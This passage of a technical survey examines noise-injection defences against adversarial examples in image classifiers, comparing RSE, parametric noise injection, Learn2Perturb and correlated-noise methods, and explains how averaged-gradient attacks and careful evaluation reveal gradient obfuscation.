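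Noise at test time makes some of these comparisons less reliable. Randomness also weakens attacks that use only the model's answers, so the second sign may be absent even when the gradients are poor. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found that a query attack walking along the decision boundary failed against a network with noise in every convolutional layer, because the boundary moved with each query. Random sampling can instead give false positives. If a classifier gets an unperturbed image right in 99.9% of draws, 100,000 samples will include about 100 errors from the noise alone, so any perturbation found this way has to be checked with new draws.

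Passing all five tests doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation, and Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their list might not cover every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), later work often treated passing as sufficient evidence that a defence didn't obfuscate gradients. The paper's counterexample is parametric noise injection, which shows none of the five signs but loses its advantage over a noise-free network under PGD with averaged gradients.

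A more direct check is to remove the randomness and search for misleading inputs without gradients. Additive feature noise is simple to make deterministic, because adding a fixed n before a linear layer only changes that layer's biases. For deterministic classifiers, Lucas and colleagues propose picking one to six random directions in pixel space and testing a grid of points along them, within the perturbation budget. They then run PGD in the same small space to check whether it finds the misleading inputs that the grid found.

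They demonstrated the method on a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Of the images on which any method could fool the network, the grid search succeeded on 95% and a single run of PGD on 63%. On an undefended network, a single PGD run succeeded on 92%. The grid search covers very few directions, so it can reveal obfuscation but can't establish that a network is robust.

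### How many draws each side uses

The attacker and the defender can each choose how many draws to average, and the two choices affect measured robustness differently. Däubener and Fischer analyse the case in which the scores are linear in the input for every draw. The attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of draws, and the classifier then uses another set. Let m be the margin for the classifier's draws, ∇m its gradient with respect to the input, and α the angle between δ and the direction that lowers this margin fastest. With two classes, the attack fails exactly when α is at least 90° or

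m / (‖∇m‖ cos α) > ‖δ‖.

When an attacker averages over T draws of the noise, the variance of the attack direction falls in proportion to 1/T, which tends to make α smaller. Däubener and Fischer tested this on CIFAR-100 with an adversarially trained network, after adding random variation to the last layer's weights. They give the ℓ∞ budget as 8/225, probably a misprint for 8/255.

| Attacker's draws | Robust accuracy | Average cos α |
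|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.27 |

Using only one noise draw would have overstated robust accuracy by at least four percentage points. The last increase, from five draws to ten, still lowered it by 1.1 points to 43.9%, so more draws might lower it further.

More draws on the defender's side mostly improved clean accuracy. One of their CIFAR-10 networks used dropout, which sets randomly chosen features to zero, with a probability of 0.6 in both training and testing. Going from one draw to 100 raised its clean accuracy from 92.7% to 93.7%. Its robust accuracy went from 47.2% to 47.0% under a one-step ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.3 and 100 attacker draws. Among the six networks they tested this way, the largest change in robust accuracy was 3.3 points. They explain that extra draws bring the classifier's gradient closer to the attack direction but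 also shorten it, and that the two effects cancel on average.

In the earlier example of five images, by contrast, voting raised robust accuracy because several images had p a little above one half. If the model classifies most attacked images correctly on almost every draw or wrongly on almost every draw, or if gains and losses balance, averaging more draws changes robust accuracy little. An evaluator can't know which case applies without measuring it.

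Däubener and Fischer's derivation suggests that the angle α left after the attacker averages many draws gives no protection on average. They conclude instead that an attacker can never average away the whole benefit of randomness, because the classifier's own draws remain unknown and α stays above zero. But those draws are independent of the attacker's, so the expected fall in the margin depends only on δ and the mean gradient. An attacker who has taken enough draws to align δ with the mean gradient therefore achieves the same expected fall as against a deterministic network with that gradient.

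Noise can still help if the gradients from different draws partly cancel, so that their mean is small relative to the margin. An attacker could not undo this gain by averaging over more draws. However, the gain would come from the averaged classifier's small gradient rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise, and a deterministic network with an equally small gradient would have it too.

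### Repeated attempts

Uncertainty about the next noise draw protects even less against the repeated tries described earlier. A perturbed image with a 20% chance of fooling the classifier on each independent try has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of fooling it at least once in ten tries. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker can reuse the same perturbation and needs to see only the class the model returns, not its scores. The threat is realistic where queries are easy to make, a failed attempt carries no penalty, and a single success is enough.

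The 89% applies when the attack has the same 20% chance of success on every image. If it always works on a fifth of the images and never on the rest, the average is still 20%, but ten tries also succeed on only 20%. A single-draw average of 20% is therefore compatible with anything from 20% to 89% after ten tries. Evaluators can narrow this range by recording the success rate for each image over many draws.

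Fixing the noise in advance stops repeated tries from helping an attacker, but it also lets a white-box attacker optimise against the exact values. Lucas and colleagues measured how this affects robustness on CIFAR-10 for three defences that add noise to the pixels. Once randomized smoothing averaged around five noisy copies, it was about equally robust to PGD with fresh and with fixed noise. A defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model (a network that scores how plausible an image is) gave nearly identical results with both kinds of noise.

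The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to restore noisy images. Fixing the noise did lower this defence's robust accuracy, from 88% with fresh noise to 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and with three the difference disappeared. Lucas and colleagues infer that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic restoration step. The 21-point gap between fresh and fixed noise may be a real benefit of variation, since a perturbation fitted to one pattern may fail on another, or the attack may be worse at finding perturbations when the pattern changes.

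### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that averaging at least forces the attacker to do more computation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of draws, T, which has to grow with the square of the desired improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio. If a defender could lower the ratio per draw from 0.2 to 0.02 without ruining clean accuracy, the attacker would need 2,500 draws instead of 25 to reach a ratio of 1. Dhillon and colleagues estimated that one gradient for 512 images took about 0.6 hours on eight graphics processors with 100 draws, and about six hours with 1,000.

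That is a heavy burden for a researcher evaluating a whole test set, but 0.6 hours for 512 images is only about four seconds each. Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, and that merely slowing an attack down does not increase robustness. They cite a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging over those choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

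Some networks trained with noise keep part of their advantage under averaging. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer during both training and testing, on CIFAR-10. They used a noise strength of 0.2 at the first layer, where the noise falls on the image, and 0.1 at the inner layers, without rescaling it to the size of the features. Averaging ten gradients per step lowered the network's robust accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and averaging more gradients had diminishing effects. Noise the network had not been trained with gave almost no robustness against attackers who took it into account.

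A real gain in robustness would produce a plateau like this, since more averaging should eventually stop helping the attacker. But the corrected SAP also withstood a long attack with averaged gradients, then fell to 0.1% when the attacker changed the gradient. Dziedzic and Krishnan interpret the RobustNet result as partial gradient obfuscation, in which averaging helps the attacker but does not recover fully useful gradients.

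To establish that a gain is real, defenders would need to show that robust accuracy stays level as the attacker uses more noise draws, steps and restarts. It should also hold against gradients from the noise-free and fixed-noise versions of the network, and against perturbations made on other models. It should exceed the robust accuracy of a comparable network that never had noise. Passing these tests would support the claim but not prove it, because a better attack could still appear. Past results are discouraging. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from its re-tests that randomness rarely helps a defence unless the design depends on it in a principled way.

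### What an adequate evaluation reports

An evaluation should report results for several values of T, the number of draws per step, because a single value can't show whether the attack has converged. The number of steps matters just as much. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long an attack took to converge, whereas the original iterative attack on SAP used at most four at the budgets reported above.

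Restarts run the attack again from a new random point within the budget and keep the best result. In the small-subspace test by Lucas and colleagues, running PGD 20 times instead of once raised the share of vulnerable images found from 63% to 91%. With a noisy classifier, restarts can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Suppose a perturbation has no effect and the classifier is right in 95% of draws. If the evaluator checks each of five restarts with one draw and counts any error as a success, the attack appears to work 23% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose the best perturbation first and then score it on new draws.

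Evaluators have to specify how many draws decide whether an attack succeeds and how those draws are combined. If a perturbed image gets the right class in 10% of draws, it counts as robust 10% of the time when one draw decides. Under the lenient rule that Athalye and colleagues applied to SAP, where one correct answer in ten draws is enough, it counts as robust 65% of the time. If the attacker needs only one error in ten draws, it almost never counts as robust. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes a randomized defence of its own, argues that the fair target is the class with the highest expected score. Evaluators should then use enough draws to estimate that score accurately before they declare an attack successful. The paper notes that the usual 10 to 30 draws are used both to compute the attack and to judge it. Judging by expected score suits a defender who averages many draws in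 use, but not one who answers from a single draw.

The last requirement is a noise-free model for comparison, with the same architecture, data, training schedule and adversarial training. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether the noise or the rest of the training produced the robustness. Popovic and colleagues provide a useful template. They trained a 50-layer network on 100 ImageNet classes with and without noise, using the same adversarial training for both. They attacked the noisy versions with ten steps and five restarts, averaging over 25 noise draws at each step. The attack on the noise-free network used the same steps and restarts but no averaging, because a deterministic network doesn't need it.

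## Fixed and learned noise strengths, layer by layer

A defender who adds noise at several layers has to choose a strength for each one. The simplest approach is to set the strengths by hand, as Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) did in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*. Their defence, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), puts a noise layer before every convolutional layer, so the first adds noise to the image and the rest add it to features. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, they used σ = 0.2 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and σ = 0.1 at every inner layer, regardless of the scale of that layer's features.

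### Random Self-Ensemble

RSE trains on clean images and draws new noise for every update. At test time it runs each image through the network several times, averages the class probabilities and returns the class with the highest average. Liu and colleagues used 50 passes in their comparisons, although accuracy on clean images stopped improving after about ten.

"Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-Ensemble" (RSE) uses Jensen's inequality to justify training on single draws of the noise. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and the average loss over draws is never smaller than the loss of the averaged probability. If two draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their losses average 0.40, while the averaged probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. The average single-draw loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss of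 the averaged classifier, and training lowers that bound. Because the training images are clean, this argument explains RSE's accuracy on clean images but not its robustness.

To explain robustness, Liu and colleagues expand the loss to second order. The resulting penalty is the trace of the loss's second derivatives, which measures curvature. They interpret it as a limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the loss to the change in the input that causes it. The penalty restrains steepness somewhat, through the Jacobian term derived earlier, but it doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant, because a steep linear function has a large Lipschitz constant and no curvature.

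Training with the noise was essential. When Liu and colleagues added noise only at test time, accuracy on unattacked images fell to about 20%. They tested the full defence against the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus c times a term that rewards misclassification, so a larger c gives misclassification more weight relative to keeping the perturbation small.

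| c | No defence | RSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.06 | 5.1% | 79.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 34.8% |

The attacker in these tests knew about the randomization, and Liu and colleagues adapted the attack's objective to it, following a method for attacking ensembles. However, the same c can produce perturbations of different sizes on different networks, so the percentages are not robust accuracies at a stated perturbation budget.

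Averaging over 50 passes raised accuracy by about eight points over a single pass when c was below 0.4. Averaging lowered accuracy when c was above 1, which corresponded to an average ℓ2 perturbation of more than 0.93. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because most passes give the wrong answer under such a strong attack.

Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training with PGD did slightly better than RSE but took about ten times as long. In a comparison by He and colleagues, RSE had 40% robust accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training had 46.1%. The clean accuracies were similar, but the architectures differed. Dziedzic and Krishnan's RobustNet added noise in the same places as RSE and at the same two strengths, and it lost about 10% of its robust accuracy to attacks that used averaged gradients.

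### Parametric noise injection

He and colleagues object that nobody can realistically find the best strength for each layer by hand. Their parametric noise injection (PNI) learns the strengths together with the weights. For a tensor v, which can hold the input, the weights of a layer or its activations, PNI computes

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + αηᵢ, with ηᵢ ~ N(0, s²) and s = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢ − μ)² ).

Here μ is the mean of the N values in the tensor, s is their standard deviation, and α is a trainable coefficient, so the noise strength is αs. In the default version, all values in a tensor share one α, which starts at 0.25, so the noise strength starts at a quarter of the standard deviation. The preprint and the re-test by Popovic and colleagues both omit the square from the formula for s. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so that formula would give no noise, but He and colleagues' text makes clear that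 s is the standard deviation.

Because the noise scales with s, the network can't make it relatively smaller by enlarging its features, as it can with RSE. But training can shrink the noise directly by reducing α.

Training on clean images does just that. Write T for the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the values in the tensor. Averaged over the noise, the loss is approximately

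E[ℓ(v + αη)] ≈ ℓ(v) + (α²s²/2) T,

and its derivative with respect to α is αs²T. If T is positive, each gradient step with learning rate ρ multiplies α by about 1 − ρs²T. Suppose ρs²T is 0.001. After 5,000 steps, α has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.0017. He and colleagues exempted α from weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, but the loss was enough to shrink it. After ordinary training of a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10, every α was below 0.01. The network had 92.1% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy under PGD.

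He and colleagues therefore combine PNI with adversarial training, weighting the losses on clean and perturbed images equally. They describe the result as a trade-off in which a larger α strengthens the defence and a smaller α improves accuracy on clean images. The expansion suggests how perturbed images can keep α from shrinking. An attack moves an image to a point where the loss is high. If the loss falls in most directions around that point, T is negative, and more noise lowers the average loss. This is the case described earlier, in which an attacked point lies in a narrow pocket of the wrong class and noise can move it back out.

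Most of the learned noise was near the front of the network. With noise on the weights, α was between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five layers and 0.033 or less in the other fifteen. The noise had to be active while PGD generated the training perturbations. When He and colleagues switched it off at that stage, one layer's α grew to 5.856, which they attribute to a probable gradient explosion, and almost all the noise disappeared from the other layers. Clean accuracy was only 71.0% and robust accuracy 18.1%.

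This dependence on the training attack matters because, at each of its seven steps, PGD followed a gradient computed with a single noise draw. Training therefore adjusts α to an attack that the noise weakens.

### Noise on activations and noise on weights

Zhezhi He and colleagues prefer to add the noise to the weights, which is not strictly feature noise but does randomize the features. Suppose a unit computes y = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ from its inputs v. If noise of strength αs is added to the activation, y changes by a random amount with standard deviation αs, whatever the image. If the noise is added to the weights, y changes by Σᵢ αηᵢvᵢ, which has standard deviation αs‖v‖, where s is now the spread of the weights. The disturbance therefore grows with the length of the input vector.

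In a convolutional layer, weight noise also produces similar errors at positions with similar input patches, because the layer applies the same noisy weights everywhere. The correlation between a unit's errors at two positions equals the cosine of the angle between the two patches. With independent activation noise, errors at different positions are uncorrelated.

In a piecewise linear network, activation noise changes the gradient only by switching units on or off, while weight noise changes it directly, even when every unit stays in the same state. Different draws of weight noise are therefore more likely to be vulnerable to different perturbations, which is necessary for randomness alone to help. Weight noise also makes the gradient from a single draw less reliable, so it can also make the network seem more robust than it is.

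On ResNet-20, weight noise gave the highest robust accuracy. He et al. used seven-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, without averaging over noise draws. They also tested each noise-trained network with its noise switched off.

| Location of noise | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, noise on | Robust accuracy, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 83.8% | – | 39.1% |
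| Weights | 84.9% | 45.9% | 31.5% |
| Image | 85.1% | 43.3% | 34.9% |
| Layer outputs | 85.2% | 43.8% | 33.9% |
| Layer inputs | 84.7% | 43.6% | 33.5% |

Every version beats adversarial training on both measures with the noise on, but turning the noise off leaves each one four to eight points less robust than the network trained without noise. The learned weights alone are therefore more vulnerable, and the whole gain comes from randomness at test time, against which an attack that uses one noise draw per step is weakest.

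He et al. repeated the test with weight noise on seven networks of different depths and widths. In six of them, the noise-free version was less robust than plain adversarial training. The exception was the deepest, ResNet-56, where the noise-free version scored 41.6% and plain adversarial training scored 40.1%. The larger networks generally lost less robustness when the noise was removed.

He and colleagues acknowledge that gradient obfuscation is possible but reject it as the main explanation for the gain in robust accuracy. Besides the five warning signs, they cite a test with up to 100 PGD steps, in which robust accuracy stopped falling at about 40 steps and stayed above that of adversarial training. They reason that more steps should eventually have removed the gain if it came from unreliable gradients. But stochastic activation pruning also withstood a long attack before failing against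 one that used a different gradient.

He and colleagues also exchanged perturbations between two ResNet-18 networks, one trained with PNI and one with plain adversarial training. Each network had about 75% accuracy on the other's perturbed images, which they take as evidence that noise does not weaken the attack. A more direct test would be to generate perturbations with the PNI network's noise off and apply them to the same network with the noise on, because the noise-free gradients are exact and the weights are the same in both cases.

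### The re-test on ImageNet

In their re-test on 100 ImageNet classes, Popovic and colleagues put PNI's noise on either the weights or the layer outputs of ResNet-50. These are some of their results at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, with the noise-free network for comparison:

| Noise | Clean accuracy | PGD, one draw per step | PGD, 25 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
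| Layer outputs, one α per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Weights, one α per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one α per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

The network with activation noise looks 4.2 points more robust than the noise-free network against ordinary PGD, but it is 8.3 points less robust when the attack averages gradients. The network with weight noise gains more under ordinary PGD and loses less under averaging, but it also ends up less robust than the noise-free network.

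Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal with five versions of PNI on ResNet-50 and three on a vision transformer, each at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. All sixteen noisy networks had higher clean accuracy than their noise-free counterparts and higher robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, but lower robust accuracy under averaged PGD. For the transformer, which had noise on only one set of weights in each block, robust accuracy under averaged PGD was just 1.1 to 1.7 points lower.

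The smallest of these losses are uncertain, because the attack's five restarts may have exaggerated its success on the noisy networks. If the best restart was selected using single draws of the noise, this could account for a point or two, but probably not for a loss of eight points. The noisy networks still did better under the ordinary PGD attack, which also had five restarts.

One-step attacks would have led to a different conclusion, because all six noisy transformers were more accurate than the noise-free ones under the fast gradient sign method, even with averaged gradients. An evaluator who averages gradients over the noise but takes only one step can still overestimate a defence.

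### Did the noise only exchange robustness for clean accuracy?

Milder adversarial training also raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. The noise-free ResNet-50 had 78.12% clean accuracy when trained at 4/255 and 82.90% when trained at 2/255. With activation noise, the network trained at 4/255 had 82.08%, close to the noise-free network trained at 2/255.

A plausible cause is that the noise weakens the perturbations used in training. If a noisy gradient has the wrong sign for some pixels, the training image moves less far towards misclassification than the budget allows, and the network learns to resist a weaker attack. The effect should be stronger in the re-test, because Popovic and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training that takes only one gradient step per image, so no later step can correct errors in the gradient. He and colleagues used seven steps, yet their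 results show a similar shift. ResNet-20 trained with weight noise but tested without it gained 1.6 points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training and lost 7.7 points of robust accuracy. This comparison doesn't depend on how the attacker averages, because there is no randomness at test time.

If this explanation is complete, a defender could get the same balance of clean and robust accuracy without noise by choosing a smaller training budget. An evaluator could check this by using perturbations of up to 4/255 to attack the noise-free network trained at 2/255. A robust accuracy of about 43% would mean that the activation noise had only moved the model along the existing trade-off, while a higher figure would mean that the noise had made the trade-off worse. Popovic and colleagues tested each network only at its own training budget, so their results don't include this comparison.

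The results at 2/255 suggest that noise can reduce robust accuracy by more than the gain in clean accuracy justifies. Weight noise with one α per layer raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 82.90% to 83.16%, and lowered robust accuracy under averaged gradients by 2.7 points, from 65.44% to 62.70%. Activation noise with one α per layer raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 6.4. Without noise-free networks trained at intermediate budgets, we can't say exactly how large a loss would be reasonable for these gains.

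### Learn2Perturb

In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) argue that PNI's noise is too weak because α keeps shrinking, even under adversarial training. Their method adds Gaussian noise after each convolution and learns a separate strength θ for every feature. It trains the network for 20 epochs without noise, then alternates between updating the weights and updating θ, holding the other fixed each time. Both steps use adversarial training.

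To stop θ from collapsing, Jeddi and colleagues set a minimum value for it and add the term −γ√θ/τ to the loss. The designer chooses the constant γ, and τ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … up to the current epoch. The term rewards stronger noise by pushing θ upward with strength γ/(2τ√θ), which is greatest when θ is small.

A simple calculation shows what the method learns. Suppose that noise in one feature raises the training loss by kθ²/2, where k is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that feature. The upward and downward pushes balance when

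θ = ( γ / (2τk) )^(2/3).

A feature with eight times the sensitivity k therefore gets a quarter of the noise. The overall level still depends on γ, which the designer sets by hand, so training mainly determines how the noise is distributed among the features. As τ grows from 1 to about 5.2 over 100 epochs, the balance point falls to about a third of its initial value. Unlike PNI's α, θ is an absolute standard deviation, so training can also weaken the noise relative to the features by enlarging them.

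Letting the loss influence this distribution appears to help. In one variant, Jeddi and colleagues updated θ using only the added term, without regard to each feature's sensitivity. On an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10, this variant had 82.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.3% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 85.3% and 56.1% for the full method. The overall noise level may also have differed, so the distribution may not explain the whole gap.

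Adversarial training without noise gave 85.5% clean and 43.9% robust accuracy on the same architecture. Learn2Perturb raised robust accuracy by about 12 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The PGD attack in this comparison used one random draw per step, but Jeddi and colleagues also tested an attack that averaged the gradient over 80 draws per step. Under the averaged attack, robust accuracy was 53.3% for Learn2Perturb, 48.7% for PNI and 51.2% for Adv-BNN, which learns a probability distribution over the weights and combines it with adversarial training. If these figures refer to the same 18-layer architecture, averaging reduced robust accuracy by less than three points for Learn2Perturb and less than one point for PNI.

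For PNI, this conflicts with the pattern Popovic and colleagues later found on ImageNet. The two tests differ in dataset, architecture and training attack, any of which could change how well the noise-trained weights resist attack. Jeddi and colleagues normally ran PGD for only seven steps, while Popovic and colleagues used ten steps and five restarts. The CIFAR-10 result is evidence that some learned-noise networks keep an advantage under averaging, but it comes from a fairly short attack.

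Their tests with C&W give another reason for caution. This attack has a confidence setting, κ, which is the amount by which a wrong class's score must exceed the correct class's score for the attack to count as successful. With κ = 0, any change to a wrong class is enough.

| κ | Adversarial training | PNI | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 66.9% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 76.4% |
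| 2 | 0.0% | 16.0% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 34.8% |

C&W tries to keep the perturbation small but sets no upper limit on it, so a properly working attack should eventually fool any of these networks, as it does the deterministic one. On a noisy network, the attack can count a slightly perturbed image as a success because of a single noise draw, even though the network classifies the same image correctly on the next draw. A larger κ forces the attack to push the image further across the boundary, where the network classifies it correctly on fewer draws. As a result, PNI's accuracy falls from 66.9% to 0.8%.

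Learn2Perturb's 83.6% accuracy at κ = 0 is therefore weak evidence of how large a perturbation it can withstand. Even the 34.8% at κ = 5 resembles the third warning sign of gradient obfuscation, in which an unbounded attack fails on some images. Jeddi and colleagues nevertheless report that the method passes all five tests. An informative C&W evaluation would average over the noise, increase κ until accuracy approached zero, and report the size of the resulting perturbations.

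### Random means and spreads

Noise can also act on a whole channel, the grid of values that one convolutional filter produces across an image. If the channel has mean μ and standard deviation s, the defender draws random replacements μ′ and s′ near those values and computes

z′ = s′(z − μ)/s + μ′

for every value z in the channel. The idea has some motivation in the behaviour of attacks, since adversarial perturbations can shift these channel statistics as well as individual features. Randomly changing them in training might teach the later layers to rely on them less.

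Unlike independent noise on each feature, a random μ′ shifts all the values in a channel by the same amount. On an 8×8 channel, independent noise of strength σ typically moves the channel's mean by only σ/8, because the 64 noise values largely cancel. The random factor s′/s also rescales the gradient that passes through the channel, so different draws can give gradients in different directions.

The operation is differentiable, so an attacker can draw μ′ and s′ repeatedly and average the gradients, as with additive noise. A test of this defence therefore needs to use averaged gradients too.

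### Noise against an attack on hidden features

In 2023, Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki designed feature noise to defend against a specific, unusual kind of adversarial image. IRCN (2023), a neurointelligence institute where Ohki is a deputy director, describes pairs of images that look the same to a person and are far apart in pixel space but close together in the space of a hidden layer. An undefended network classifies one correctly and the other wrongly, for example mistaking a bird for a monkey.

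Noise in the hidden layer may suit this attack if the correct and incorrect images are close together there. Moderate noise can then carry the features from one to the other, and averaging over the noise can blur the difference. Pixel noise would have to span a much larger distance and would damage the image more. Ordinary adversarial perturbations instead make a small change to the pixels, which the network's layers amplify into a larger change in the features.

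IRCN reports that Ukita and Ohki added noise at the input or at hidden layers and measured how many adversarial images the network then classified correctly. It concludes that noise in the later hidden layers can reduce vulnerability to certain attacks. The images shown had fooled a network without the noise, so classifying them correctly does not show that the network would resist an attacker who averages over the noise. A University of Tokyo press release says the defence works only on the type of attack tested, and in it Ukita warns that future attackers may find ways around the noise.

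*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) includes a feature-noise defence among its baselines. Its own method combines several versions of an image's hidden features. Adding this method to the feature-noise baseline slightly improved the result under an attack that also used feature noise. When the attack's perturbation size was limited, the method alone did better than the feature-noise baseline.

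## Noise shaped to particular directions in feature space

Learn2Perturb gives every feature its own noise strength but draws the noise for each feature independently. A defender can also correlate the noise, so that it tends to push some features in the same direction and others in opposite directions. A covariance matrix C describes such noise. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise on each feature, and each off-diagonal entry Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between the noise on features i and j.

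### Circles and ellipses

If a layer has only two features, each image can be plotted as a point, with one feature on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical. Adding many separate noise samples to the same point produces a cloud of dots. If the noise's covariance matrix C is a multiple of the identity matrix, the cloud is round. If C is diagonal, the cloud can be an ellipse, but only one stretched along the horizontal or vertical axis. A full covariance matrix can tilt the ellipse to any angle.

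The decision boundary is a line through this picture, and only the spread of the cloud across that line affects the answer. From here on, let g stand for the gradient of the margin with respect to the features, and call the layers above the noise the head. The noise n changes the margin by about g·n, which has variance

Var(g·n) = gᵀCg = Σᵢⱼ gᵢCᵢⱼgⱼ.

In the linear model, a single draw therefore gives the correct class with probability Φ(m/√(gᵀCg)). Suppose g has length 1 and points at 45° to both axes. The four noise distributions below each have a total variance of 2.

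| Shape of the noise | gᵀCg | Clean point (m = 1) | Attacked point (m = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 1.0 | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| Flat ellipse (variances 1.8 and 0.2) | 1.0 | 84.1% | 30.9% |
| Same ellipse, tilted to lie along g | 1.8 | 77.2% | 35.5% |
| Same ellipse, tilted to lie along the boundary | 0.2 | 98.7% | 13.2% |

Two noises of equal total strength can reduce clean accuracy by very different amounts. With 500 features and an average variance of 1, gᵀCg equals 1 for round noise and can be anywhere from 0 to 500 for other shapes. The flat ellipse does no better than the circle here because the gradient is equally large along both axes, and a diagonal covariance can't tilt the ellipse away from them.

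Noise that barely moves the margin rarely changes an answer, so it does little harm to clean accuracy but also corrects few errors, as the last column shows. Shaping the noise can have more effect through training. In the training penalty derived earlier, gᵀCg replaces σ²‖∇m‖², so the head learns to be insensitive to changes in the noisy directions but can still use the directions with little noise.

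### Colored noise injection

Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, let adversarial training choose the shape. They extend parametric noise injection (PNI), whose noise is independent for each value, by setting

C = Λ + VVᵀ,

where Λ is diagonal and V has one row per noisy value and only M columns. To draw the noise, they add independent noise with covariance Λ to V times a vector of M standard normal values. Each column of V is a direction in which many values move together.

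Restricting V to a few columns makes the method practical. A convolutional layer with 36,864 weights would need a full covariance matrix of about 1.4 billion entries, whereas Λ and V with M = 5 together have about 221,000. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a few shared directions raised robust accuracy, but too many lowered it again, which they attribute to having too many parameters.

They averaged these results for ResNet-20 over ten runs:

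| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| With independent noise on weights (PNI) | 82.8% | 46.1% |
| With correlated noise on weights | 78.5% | 48.8% |
| With correlated noise on layer outputs | 83.4% | 45.5% |
| With correlated noise on both | 77.1% | 46.1% |

Correlating the noise on the weights raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points. The trade-off was better on a wider network, where robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.8% and clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. For noise on the features themselves, the nearest comparison is with He and colleagues, who reported 85.2% clean and 43.8% robust accuracy with independent noise on the layer outputs. Correlation again seems to have raised robust accuracy a little and lowered clean accuracy by a similar amount.

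The attack used as many steps as the one in training and, as far as the paper describes it, did not average gradients over noise draws. When the number of steps was raised to as many as 100, robust accuracy for correlated weight noise fell to about 33% and levelled off. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a sign of true robustness, but 33% is below the 39.1% that plain adversarial training achieved against seven steps. They give no figure for adversarial training under the longer attack, so it is unclear whether the advantage of correlated noise survives it. Against perturbations made on another network, accuracy was 54.1% with correlated noise and 58.8% with adversarial training.

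Correlated noise doesn't have to be learned. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, randomize each channel's mean and standard deviation, as in the operation described above. For a given image, the noise in a channel then has only two directions, one that shifts all the values equally and one that stretches them about their mean. The noise strength depends on how much these statistics vary across a batch, so the prediction for one image depends slightly on the other images in the batch.

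Wang and colleagues found that channel statistics vary less from image to image after an attack, and they use noise to restore some of that variation. They report robust accuracies of 50% to 80% under the C&W attack for many models whose accuracy otherwise collapsed. But tests of Learn2Perturb showed that noise can undo the small perturbations C&W finds but fail to protect against slightly larger ones.

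### Weight-covariance alignment

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, deliberately make gᵀCg large. They add the noise to the last features before the final linear layer, so the head is linear and the margin formula holds exactly for two classes. Let s = √(gᵀCg), and suppose an attack within the budget can lower the noise-free margin by at most Δ. The probability of an error rises from Φ(−m/s) to at most Φ((Δ − m)/s). Since the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), the attack adds at most

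Δ / √(2π gᵀCg)

to the probability of an error. More noise along g makes this bound smaller.

The bound limits the gap between clean and robust accuracy, but not robust accuracy itself. Take m = 1 and Δ = 1.5. With s = 1, the attack raises the chance of an error from 15.9% to 69.1%, a gap of 53 points. With s = 3, the chance rises from 36.9% to 56.6%, a gap of only 20 points, largely because the clean error has more than doubled. The classification loss has to prevent this by enlarging the clean margins. The full training objective is

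classification loss − Σₖ ln(wₖᵀCwₖ) + λ‖W‖²,

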